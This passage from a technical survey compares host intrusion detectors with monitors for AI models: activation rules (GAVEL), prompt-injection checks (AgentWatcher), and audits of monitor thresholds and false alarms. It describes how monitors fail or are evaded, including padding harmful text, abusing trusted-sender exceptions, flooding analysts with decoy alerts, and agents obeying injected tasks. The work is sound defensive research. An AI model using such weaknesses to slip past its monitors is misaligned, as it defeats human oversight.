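SLEUTH and HOLMES describe attackers' goals, so they can detect a new malicious program if it is used for familiar goals. They are weaker against an attacker who works inside one process's memory without making system calls. HOLMES may also fail to connect the parts of an attack that enters at two points with no information flow between them.

Maintaining the rules takes continual work. Someone has to list the trusted addresses, sensitive files and suspicious commands, and Inam and colleagues note that HOLMES needs analysts to assign a severity to each technique by hand. Exceptions also accumulate, and SLEUTH has them for the login server, the shell's command history and software installers. With the installer exception in place, SLEUTH raised no alarms on four Ubuntu servers that were installing updates.

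Attackers can also exploit every exception to a rule. The false alarms in HOLMES's live test came from administrators who logged in remotely from untrusted addresses. Milajerdi and colleagues propose trusting the processes that the login server starts, as Hossain and colleagues do after a successful login. An intruder with a stolen password would then be trusted too. This happened in one of the DARPA attacks, which SLEUTH could reconstruct because the intruder then downloaded and ran new programs.

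HOLMES tries to make its exceptions narrower. The web server nginx reads the password file once when it starts, which is harmless, but ignoring all its reads of that file would hide a later theft. HOLMES learns from harmless runs how many bytes normally flow between the file and nginx, and ignores only reads within that amount. This makes it partly an anomaly detector, so it needs a training period free of attacks.

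### GAVEL: rules over activations

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply the practice of shared rules to activations. Their basic unit is the cognitive element, which describes one aspect of what a model is doing or discussing, such as making a threat, telling someone to click a link, or taxation. The first vocabulary has 23 elements. A developer builds a monitor from them as follows:

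1. Write short texts that evoke one element. For threats, one example is "You will regret this unless you pay me." The experiments used 300 texts per element, all generated by GPT-4.1.
2. Ask the model to revise each text while thinking about the element. Recording the model during this revision gave a clearer signal than having it simply read the text.
3. For each token of the revision, record the attention outputs. These are the information that attention collects from earlier tokens, combined into one list of numbers per layer, and not the attention weights that AttnTrace uses. On Mistral 7B, GAVEL joins the lists from the middle and later layers.
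4. Train a multi-label classifier on these lists. It gives each element its own probability, so several can be high at once.
5. Mark an element as present if its probability passes a threshold at any token in a window. In most experiments the window was the whole conversation.
6. Check the marks against a Boolean rule, which combines them with AND, OR and NOT.

The phishing rule is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

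Suppose a user asks a model to write an email telling a bank's customers to click a link and confirm their accounts. With invented numbers, the classifier might produce this:

| Element | Highest probability | Threshold | Present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create content | 0.94 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Click or enter | 0.88 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Provide or give | 0.35 | 0.65 | No |
| Personal information | 0.52 | 0.70 | No |

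The rule fires because the first element and one of the other three are present. The operator can have GAVEL stop the model or substitute a prepared reply. The alert shows which elements were present and at which tokens, so it is much more informative than a single score.

Anyone can also inspect the rule itself. Nothing in the formula refers to deception, so an honest newsletter with a registration link contains the same two elements. The elements don't need to be related either. A user might ask for a poem and, twenty messages later, for advice on storing personal information. HOLMES would require a link between the two steps, while GAVEL requires only that both occur in the window.

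The paper also gives a readable version of this rule, but it uses "grant" where the formula uses "provide". A reader can spot this mismatch in minutes, but a similar error in a classifier's training labels could go unnoticed for years.

### Detection and false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. Each kind had 100 test conversations with the misuse and 500 harmless ones on related subjects, also generated by GPT-4.1. The table gives averages on Mistral 7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm.

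| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on whole categories of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (reads text) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service (reads text) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| CAST (reads activations) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because that classifier also uses attention outputs. Its false positive rate for phishing was 35%, while GAVEL's was zero to two decimal places. General moderation services were not designed to recognise tax scams or election material, so GAVEL's lead over them means less.

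GAVEL raised more false alarms on ordinary conversations than the category classifier did. It flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a collection of general exchanges with a chatbot, and 0.8% from a collection of everyday dialogues. The category classifier flagged 3% of the UltraChat conversations and none of the everyday dialogues. The rules may be good at separating phishing from discussions of phishing but still fire on unrelated requests that happen to contain the elements a rule requires. An 8.8% rate would be a serious problem for a service with many users.

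GPT-4, now an old model, did about as well as GAVEL on the main test by reading the text. Without GAVEL's definitions, it detected 92% of the misuse on average and raised almost no false alarms, while GAVEL detected 94% and flagged 1% of the harmless conversations. When attackers surrounded the harmful content with unrelated text, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. But these attacks targeted text monitors, and Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks that suppress the elements themselves to future work.

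They also compared recording attention outputs with recording activations from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Attention outputs gave an average detection rate of 95.5% and a false positive rate of 1.0% on harmless data, compared with 82.3% and 20.4% for the MLP.

Much of the difference in detection comes from one category, racist content, where the attention version caught everything and the MLP version caught 31%. Without that category, the attention version averages 95.0% and the MLP version 88.8%. The paper's main text calls the alternative "MLP outputs", but its appendix describes values from inside the MLP. Most probes read neither, so the test does not show that attention outputs are better than the activations probes usually read.

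### Exact events and uncertain elements

Each condition in the Sigma rule is either true or false of a logged event, such as whether a path ends in `WINWORD.EXE`. If the log is accurate, the only question is whether the event was harmful. HOLMES infers more than the log records, such as an "initial compromise", but an analyst can trace each inference back to recorded events.

A GAVEL rule has the same logical form, but each of its conditions is the output of a classifier that can be wrong, and the errors combine. If the classifier catches each element 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a rule that needs two elements catches about 90% of cases, and one that needs three catches about 86%. Joining elements with OR makes a rule fire more often, including by mistake. If the classifier wrongly marks each of the three alternatives in the phishing rule 2% of the time when the model is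 writing something harmless, the rule fires in about 6% of those conversations.

Long windows add to the problem, because one misclassified token is enough to mark an element as present. With an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens and independent errors, an absent element would be marked as present in 18% of 2,000-token conversations. Errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so the real figure should be lower, but a threshold that works for short chats may not work for long agent runs.

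An analyst can still check a GAVEL alert by reading the marked tokens. However, if the marked sentence contains no threat, the analyst cannot tell from the alert whether the classifier made a mistake or the model was processing something that its text does not show. Detecting such hidden processing is the main reason to monitor activations.

Rules over activations are only sometimes as easy to change as rules over system events. A developer can recombine existing elements without retraining anything, but a new element requires new texts, a retrained classifier and a new threshold. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to write the elements, texts and rules. On outside data, its rules caught 91% to 98% of hate speech and political content but only 76% of phishing.

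### Moving rules between models

HOLMES can use one set of rules for Windows, Linux and FreeBSD because its developers grouped equivalent events. A rule about reading, for example, matches `FileIoRead` on Windows and `read` on Linux. Anyone can check the grouping against the systems' documentation.

GAVEL's rules and example texts also don't depend on the model. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same ones on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but had to record activations and train a classifier for each. They report that the rules worked on all four, although smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier signals. Within one model, the elements also transferred between languages. With English training texts, the phishing rule caught 95% of cases in English and Spanish and 86% in Mandarin.

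So the definition of the misuse and the material for building a detector transfer, but the error rates have to be measured again. Two companies could adopt the same phishing rule and catch different conversations, and neither would know this from reading the rule. People who share such rules should therefore also share harmful and harmless test conversations so that each recipient can measure its own version. All four models are small, and none of the tests involved agents calling tools.

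### Rules for a language model to interpret

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a later system from some of AttnTrace's developers, combines attention with rules in ordinary English. It uses attention to select the three passages that appear to have influenced an agent's action most. A second language model then reads these passages, the user's task, the action and a list of rules, and gives a short explanation and a verdict. One rule is that instructions needed to complete the user's task do not count as an injection.

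On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 73% to 71%. Each check took about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions. Like AttnTrace, the method can use an open model as a proxy if the agent's model is closed.

The contributions of the attention and the particular rules are less clear. Giving the second model the whole context instead of selected passages worked about as well on AgentDojo, though selection helped on some long documents. Rules written by a language model gave similar results to the researchers' own. The second model had been trained on 20,000 examples of injected and clean text, so it may recognise most injections whichever rules it receives. If so, the rule it cites in an explanation may not have determined the verdict.

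Rules in English are easy to adapt, but their exceptions need as much care as those in host rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a user asks an agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email should count as harmless. This exception would prevent many false alarms, but it would also cover instructions from anyone who took over Alice's account, just as SLEUTH treats an intruder with a stolen password as trusted.

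## Base rates, thresholds and false alarms

For any kind of detector, the share of alarms that correspond to real attacks depends heavily on how rare attacks are. A short calculation from host security shows how strong this effect is, and the same calculation applies to activation monitors.

### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of people with a disease and 99% of people without it. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, which is the fallacy in the title.

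For an intrusion *I* and an alarm *A*, Bayes' rule gives

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) is the false positive rate. The result, P(I | A), is the precision, the share of alarms that are real.

Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It has about a million audit records and two attempted intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting about ten records. If ten records make one event, there are 100,000 events a day and the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises one false alarm a day on average, so two thirds of its alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day for at most two real ones, and precision falls to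 2%.

The detection rate affects precision much less. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions at the stricter false positive rate, precision is still 58%. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to avoid false alarms, not to recognise attacks.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published results. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. RIPPER and the hidden Markov model, which Warrender and colleagues had tested on system calls, came close to the requirement. Axelsson thought it was hard to generalise from those two because they depended on one way of selecting the data.

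Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for the imaginary site are guesses. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks would affect far more than ten records, which gives a detector more chances to catch the intrusion. But the conclusion holds for any site where harmless events outnumber attacks by thousands to one.

Bayes' rule also gives the probability that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. At this site it is above 99.99%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right just as often, because attacks are so rare. A monitor's silence is therefore almost no evidence of how good it is.

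### The same calculation for agents

Suppose a company's agents read one million tool outputs a day, and 100 of these contain an attack. A monitor detects 95% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless outputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The next table shows the results for lower false positive rates, with the detection rate still at 95%.

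| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the monitor's original rate. Perfect detection at the original false positive rate would add only five true alarms a day and leave precision just under 1%.

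Bayes' rule has a shorter form that is convenient for trying other numbers:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of an attack × (detection rate / false positive rate)

In the example, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999 and the monitor multiplies them by 95. An operator who can't find a monitor with a larger multiplier can try to raise the starting odds by checking only outputs where attacks are more common. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 of the million outputs just before making a payment, and these contain 80 of the 100 attacks. If the same monitor checks only these, it raises 76 true alarms and about 99 false ones, and precision rises to 43%. The other 20 attacks go unchecked, so this only makes sense if most of the damage would occur through payments.

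Low precision can also be acceptable if checking an alarm costs little. With the original monitor, someone has to review about 106 alarms for each attack found. This is worthwhile if stopping an attack saves more than 106 reviews cost, as stopping a large fraudulent payment easily could. This assumes the reviewer examines the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted, citing research on operators of industrial plants. If an alarm blocks the agent automatically, the expense comes from interrupting 9,999 harmless tool outputs each day instead of from reviews.

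### Measured monitors at lower attack rates

Attacks usually make up a far larger share of published tests than of the traffic a real service would encounter. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They recalculated precision as if 2% of an agent's sessions were attacked, both for their own detectors and for AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that instructs a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. These monitors read tool calls, but precision is calculated the same way for monitors that read activations. The precision on the test data below follows from the measured rates and the mix of cases in each test.

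| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision on the test data | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on tool sequences | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 97% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 99% | 32% |

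The first two rows come from synthetic agent runs and the last two from AgentDojo. The two versions of AlignmentCheck have almost the same AUROC, but the first version would give an analyst about nine false alarms for each true alarm, and the second would give about two. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the logistic regression's precision would drop to 0.4%.

In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judges agents' steps has a detection rate of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alarms were real, because 8.1% of the test cases were bad. At the much lower base rate of one in 10,000 from the tool-output example, only 0.17% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

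The false positive rate depends on which harmless cases the monitor receives. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs meant to resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An invoice agent would encounter many hard negatives, because suppliers' emails often contain genuine requests for payment. A false positive rate measured on general conversation would therefore be of little use to its operator.

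### How alarms add up over a task

An agent may read ten emails before it makes one payment, and a false alarm on any of them can interrupt the task. If a monitor flags each harmless email with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability of no false alarm in *n* emails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate per email and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 23% of harmless tasks that involve five emails, 40% of those that involve ten and 64% of those that involve twenty.

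The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because emails in one task often resemble each other. Gao gives limits on the rate per task that hold for any kind of dependence. The rate is at least *p*, when all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, and at most *np*, when no task has more than one. For ten emails at 5% each, it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A developer can't work out the rate per task from the rate per email alone, even with a very large test set, and so has to measure whole tasks.

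Counting by task instead of by output raises both the base rate and the false positive rate, so precision barely changes. Suppose the million tool outputs belong to 100,000 tasks of ten outputs each, and 100 of these tasks contain an attack. The base rate per task is 0.1%, ten times the rate per output. But if errors are independent, a 1% false positive rate per output becomes 9.6% per task, and the monitor flags about 9,550 harmless tasks. If it still detects 95 attacks, its precision is still about 1%. Combining the false positive rate per output with the base rate per task would overstate precision almost tenfold.

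The remedy is to set the threshold on the highest score in each task, so that the false positive limit applies to the whole task. If a task has ten independent checks and the limit is 5%, each check can have a false positive rate of only about 0.5%. This higher threshold will miss some attacks that a lower one would catch.

The same problem arises inside a single long text, as with GAVEL's long windows. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that the attention probe, a common design that averages the scores of all tokens using learned weights, flagged too many harmless long inputs. One of their alternatives computes this average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful passage then stands out even in a long input, and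 a single odd token has less influence than if the probe took the highest token score. A longer text still has more windows that could trigger a false alarm, so the false positive rate has to be measured on texts as long as those the probe will monitor.

### Choosing a threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks on validation data kept separate from the training and test data. They gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary, unrelated use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead fixes the false-alarm rate in advance, setting each classifier's threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It then compares how many attacks succeed. Unlike AUROC, this method compares monitors at an alarm rate an operator might accept.

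Many provenance-based detectors, like Orthrus and Velox, set their alarm threshold to the highest score from a validation period without attacks. No event in the validation data would have caused an alarm, but Moon and colleagues point out that the size of the validation set then determines the false positive rate.

Suppose there are *N* harmless validation scores and one new harmless score, all from the same distribution and with no ties. Each of the N + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new one therefore exceeds all the others, and causes a false alarm, with probability

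1 / (N + 1)

Moon and colleagues tested this with one trained detector. A threshold taken from all 111,331 nodes of the validation day gave 2 false positives among the 281,585 test nodes. They then drew 500 validation nodes at random and set the threshold at the highest score among them, without changing the detector or the test scores. Over 100 such draws, the median number of false positives was 464, and the middle half of the draws gave between 203 and 869. The formula predicts averages of 2.5 for the full validation day and 562 for 500 nodes, so the smaller validation sample can account for nearly all of the increase.

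More validation data raises the threshold, which reduces false alarms but is likely to make the detector miss more attacks. An operator who uses this rule doesn't choose the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. A single unusual but harmless event can set the threshold for all later monitoring.

Setting the threshold at the highest validation score can produce far too many alarms. Moon and colleagues ran a released version of Kairos on 179 time windows. With a fixed threshold of 100, it caught all four attack windows and raised one false alarm. With the highest validation score, about 5, as the threshold, it caught the same four but raised 38 false alarms. The threshold of 100 came from a constant already set in PIDSMaker, and it would not necessarily suit another network.

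The validation data must also contain the right kinds of activity. On another machine, the validation period included only 70 network connections. The detector raised 10,340 false alarms in the test period, 8,496 of them for connections absent from the training data. A larger validation set with equally few connections might not have helped.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

1/(N + 1) is an average over many possible validation sets. An operator has only one, and if it happens to contain no high-scoring harmless cases, the threshold will be too low. To guard against this, the operator can calculate how many cases are needed to be confident that the true false positive rate is below a limit α.

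Suppose there are *m* independent harmless cases, and the threshold is the highest of their scores. Consider the top 5% of all the harmless scores the monitor could produce. If even one of the *m* cases falls in this top 5%, the threshold does too, and the true false positive rate is at most 5%. The threshold is too low only if all *m* cases miss the top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For a general limit α, the probability of a threshold that is too low is (1 − α)ᵐ. If the operator accepts a risk of at most δ, then

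(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms of both sides, and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, both α and δ are 0.05. The right-hand side is 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. Stricter limits need many more:

| Limit on the false positive rate | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
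| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0095% | About 31,500 |

The last row is the rate at which half the alarms were real in the example with a million tool outputs. A busy service can collect 31,500 cases quickly, but someone has to confirm that they are harmless. The cases also have to be independent. Ten attempts at the same task, or a thousand emails from the same supplier, provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases.

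With more cases than the minimum, an operator can use a score below the highest as the threshold and so detect more attacks. With 100 harmless cases and a 5% limit, Gao's method, which generalises the calculation above, allows only the second-highest score. A threshold that about five of the cases exceed could break the limit, because the sample may by chance contain fewer high scores than usual. For a 10% limit, the method allows the fifth-highest score.

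This guarantee does not cover how many attacks the monitor will catch. It also applies only if future harmless cases come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. A model update can break this condition. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC barely moved, and that resetting the threshold on harmless prompts corrected the false positive rate.

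### Gao's audit of four activation monitors

Gao applied these requirements to activation monitors in four settings, including three discussed earlier where combining activations with text brought gains. The audit tested whether a threshold that looks sound beforehand works on new cases. In each setting, Gao trained the monitors on one set of cases, used a second set to find thresholds that should keep the false positive rate below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and tested those fixed thresholds on a third.

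| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case | Harmless cases for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | One message | 69 |
| Refusals | Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an injected task | One task with an injection, attempted ten times | 100 |
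| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | One task template, with all its variants | 23 |

The ten attempts in AgentDojo represent a system that retries its tasks. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor flags any harmless attempt, and as a detection if it flags any attempt in which the agent obeyed the injection. Of the 82 test cases, 31 included both kinds of attempt and so counted towards both rates.

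The results for monitors that use only activations were:

| Setting | AUROC | Harmless flagged, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | Harmless flagged, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
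| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor reached it. Gao chose this figure for the study, and a lower rate could still be useful. The monitors fell short for different reasons in different settings, and the remedies would differ too.

For high-stakes messages, part of the problem is that only 69 harmless cases were available to set the threshold. The 5% threshold therefore had to be the highest of their scores, and the monitor then flagged just 1% of harmless messages in the test. More cases would have allowed a lower threshold and better detection. For refusals, there were plenty of harmless cases, but the monitor detected only 74.8% of positive cases even at an ordinary 5% threshold without the confidence requirement. The harmless and positive cases overlap too much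 at high scores. Some refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the results were similar without them.

The averaged AgentDojo monitor mentioned earlier had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. To see how this can happen, suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every attack and the other 92% score below every attack. A random attack then outscores a random harmless case 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of harmless cases catches no attacks. In Gao's test, the threshold was the second-highest score among the 100 harmless cases, and no attack scored above it. Gao calculated the monitor's AUROC over single attempts and its detection rate over groups of ten, so the two figures also describe slightly different tasks.

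The other AgentDojo monitor, which read the last token, had the opposite problem at the 10% limit, flagging 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets came from the same benchmark and agent but involved different user tasks. If that difference was enough to nearly double the intended false alarm rate, a company's real traffic could easily raise it further.

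An average over all cases can also hide where the alarms fall. At the 5% limit, the AgentDojo monitors caught attacks only in tasks that use the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's only two false alarms were also in Slack tasks, so its false positive rate was 14% for those tasks and 2.7% overall. A company whose agents mostly used Slack would have had far more false alarms than it would expect from the overall rate.

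Gao also recalculated the results with one attempt per case instead of ten. The detection rate of the monitor that combined text and activations ranged from 0% to 96% at the 10% limit, depending on which attempt was used. Six of the ten choices had too few harmless cases to set a 5% threshold. A detection rate measured on so few cases, using one arbitrarily chosen attempt per case, is almost meaningless.

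In ST-WebAgentBench, where the agent works in a customer-management program, the sample was too small to set a threshold. The test produced 2,237 moments at which the monitor could have raised an alarm, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless templates for setting the threshold. The formula requires 29 for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit, so Gao set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. An automatic report would show a false positive rate of 0%, although the monitor was in effect switched off.

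Developers often use AUROC to choose between versions of a monitor, which can lead them to choose the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a version to rank cases well only where the false positive rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it flagged fewer harmless requests. The method isn't reliable yet, since a similar version for the 5% limit reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

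The audit is too small to establish how often activation monitors fail. Both agent tests used one layer of the same small model, and AgentDojo had only one type of attack and two fewer positive cases than Gao had planned. Gao had already examined earlier results on the data used in the message and refusal tests. Nobody tried to evade the monitors, and Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or blocking tasks. Gao states that activation monitors do not always fail, and that in two settings they substantially improved detection at low false positive rates.

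Developers with many users are better placed to set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues were able to include real user traffic, with personal information removed, in the harmless data for their probes. Their best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. A company with one invoice agent, by contrast, may need months to collect a few hundred independent harmless tasks, and until then it cannot be confident that its false positive rate is much below 1%.

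## Sorting and investigating alerts

A threshold determines how many alarms a detector raises, but someone still has to find out which ones are real. In a large organisation, a team of analysts called a security operations centre does this for alerts from many detectors. Companies that monitor agents will need something similar and are likely to run into the same problems.

### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and speed of people who must review too many alerts, most of them false. Security teams receive more than 11,000 alerts a day on average, according to a 2020 industry report cited in *A Comparative Analysis of Difficulty Between Log and Graph-Based Detection Rule Creation* (Jansen, Bobba and Nevin). In a study by the security company FireEye, cited in *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), teams properly investigated only 4% of their alerts. *NODOZE*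 also describes the 2013 theft of 40 million card records from the retailer Target, whose staff dismissed alerts about the attack because similar alerts were common.

One supercomputing centre in Illinois recorded 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and 227 real attacks from 2002 to 2022 (Yang, 2024). Even if all the attacks had happened from 2018 to 2022, there would have been about 500,000 alerts per attack.

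A "false alarm" can mean that the detector was wrong about what happened, or that it was right but the event was harmless. Many alerts in host security are of the second kind. For example, intruders sometimes delete files to hide an intrusion, but people also delete files all day. Better detection of deletions would not help, because the analyst needs to know who deleted the file and why. Similarly, a probe may correctly detect an instruction in an email, but the user may want the agent to follow it.

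*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied how analysts judge the quality of alarms and concluded that alarms that were easier to interpret would reduce burnout and improve analysts' decisions. However, the evidence on how much harm false alarms do is mixed. Jansen and colleagues also cite an interview study by Kokulu and colleagues that reported a lack of impact from false positives.

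In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases, but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small, but the result matters for anyone who uses analysts' verdicts to train or test a detector, since analysts can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning.

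Provenance graphs should make alerts easier to explain, but they also give analysts more to read. *Are we there yet?* combined interviews, a questionnaire, a literature survey and measurements to find out why companies rarely use provenance-based tools. According to Jansen and colleagues, most industry representatives in the study thought these tools could outperform ordinary endpoint products but required too much computing and analyst time. The effort of sorting and interpreting alarms was one of the deciding factors.

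### NoDoze: scoring the whole path

NoDoze is an add-on that ranks the alerts of an existing detector. In one of its tests, a malicious program and a technical support tool each triggered an alert by connecting to another machine. The two connections looked alike, but the events around them did not. The malicious program came from a rare website and led to the encryption of many files, while the support tool ran common diagnostic commands. NoDoze uses this context as follows:

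1. Trace backward and forward from the alert through the provenance graph, and list the paths that pass through it, up to a maximum length.
2. For each event on a path, divide the number of times the source has done this to this destination by the number of times it has done the same thing to any destination. The result, *M*, is the event's estimated probability. The counts come from all the company's machines, and each machine counts an event at most once a day, so an attacker can't make an event look common by repeating it.
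3. Multiply *M* by two numbers between 0 and 1, IN for the source and OUT for the destination. For a process, these are the shares of days on which it had no new incoming or outgoing links. Files and connections get preset values, which are low for executable files and known malicious addresses.
4. Multiply the results along the path and subtract the product from 1:

   anomaly = 1 − Πᵢ (INᵢ × Mᵢ × OUTᵢ)

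5. Correct for path length, since longer paths would otherwise score higher. Then rank the alerts and merge the most anomalous paths of each into a small graph for the analyst.

For example, if a path has three events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and all the IN and OUT values are 1, the product is 0.16 and the anomaly score is 0.84. If the last event had a probability of 0.001 instead, the score would be 0.9998. An event that has never happened has a probability of zero and gives the whole path the maximum score of 1. This helps catch new attacks, but newly installed harmless software would also score highly.

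Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from 191 machines. Fifty of the alerts came from attacks they had staged, and the other 314 were false. With a cutoff that kept all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. An analyst would then have about 100 alerts to review, half of them real. For the ransomware attack, NoDoze reduced the graph from 5,948 nodes to 19.

They found this cutoff using the same alerts they tested it on, so a company that had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. Their estimate that NoDoze saves 90 hours of work assumes that each false alert takes 20 minutes to investigate. NoDoze also can't detect an attack that the original detector missed.

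One of the staged attacks exploited alert fatigue. An employee stole unreleased app designs with a script that also started many harmless processes, to keep analysts busy with false alerts until the theft was complete. NoDoze ranked the real alert first because copying the designs to a file server and sending them outside was a new chain of events at the company. Someone attacking an agent could try the same tactic by sending hundreds of harmless emails that resemble injections.

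*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) points out that triage with provenance graphs can take over a minute per alert. At one minute each, 11,000 alerts would take 183 hours to process, so a company that receives that many in a day would need at least eight processes running in parallel to keep up.

### RapSheet: ranking by attack stage

A malicious program can start several child processes, each of which triggers alerts on its own path. NoDoze scores these paths separately. Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020), in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, designed RapSheet to score them together:

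1. Match system events against rules for known attack techniques. Each match is an alert and belongs to one or more stages of an attack.
2. Find each process that triggered an alert and has no earlier alert in its backward trace. This is a possible starting point for an attack.
3. Trace forward from the starting point and put all the alerts found this way into one group, in order of time.
4. Score each alert as 2 × severity + likelihood of success, with both rated from 1 to 5.
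5. Find the longest series of alerts in the group that follows the usual order of attack stages, skipping any that do not fit, and multiply their scores.

Suppose a group contains alerts for running malicious code, exploring the system and moving to another machine, with scores of 9, 6 and 12. If they occurred in that order, the group's score is 9 × 6 × 12 = 648. If they occurred in reverse, no two follow the usual order, so the score is only 12. An attacker can't lower the score by adding actions from earlier stages, because RapSheet skips them.

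The test covered 34 machines at the security company Symantec for a week. Symantec's endpoint product raised 58,096 alerts, of which 1,104 (1.9%) came from staged attacks. RapSheet combined the alerts into 681 groups, five of which represented attacks. With a cutoff that kept all five, it removed 97.8% of the false groups, leaving about 15 false ones.

Grouping reduced the number of items to review by a factor of 85, and ranking reduced it by a further factor of about 34. RapSheet ranked groups much better when it used the order of stages, with an AUROC of 0.99, than when it multiplied the scores of all the different alerts in a group, with an AUROC of 0.79. However, three of the five groups that contained attacks came from variations of the same exercise, so the test included only three distinct attacks.

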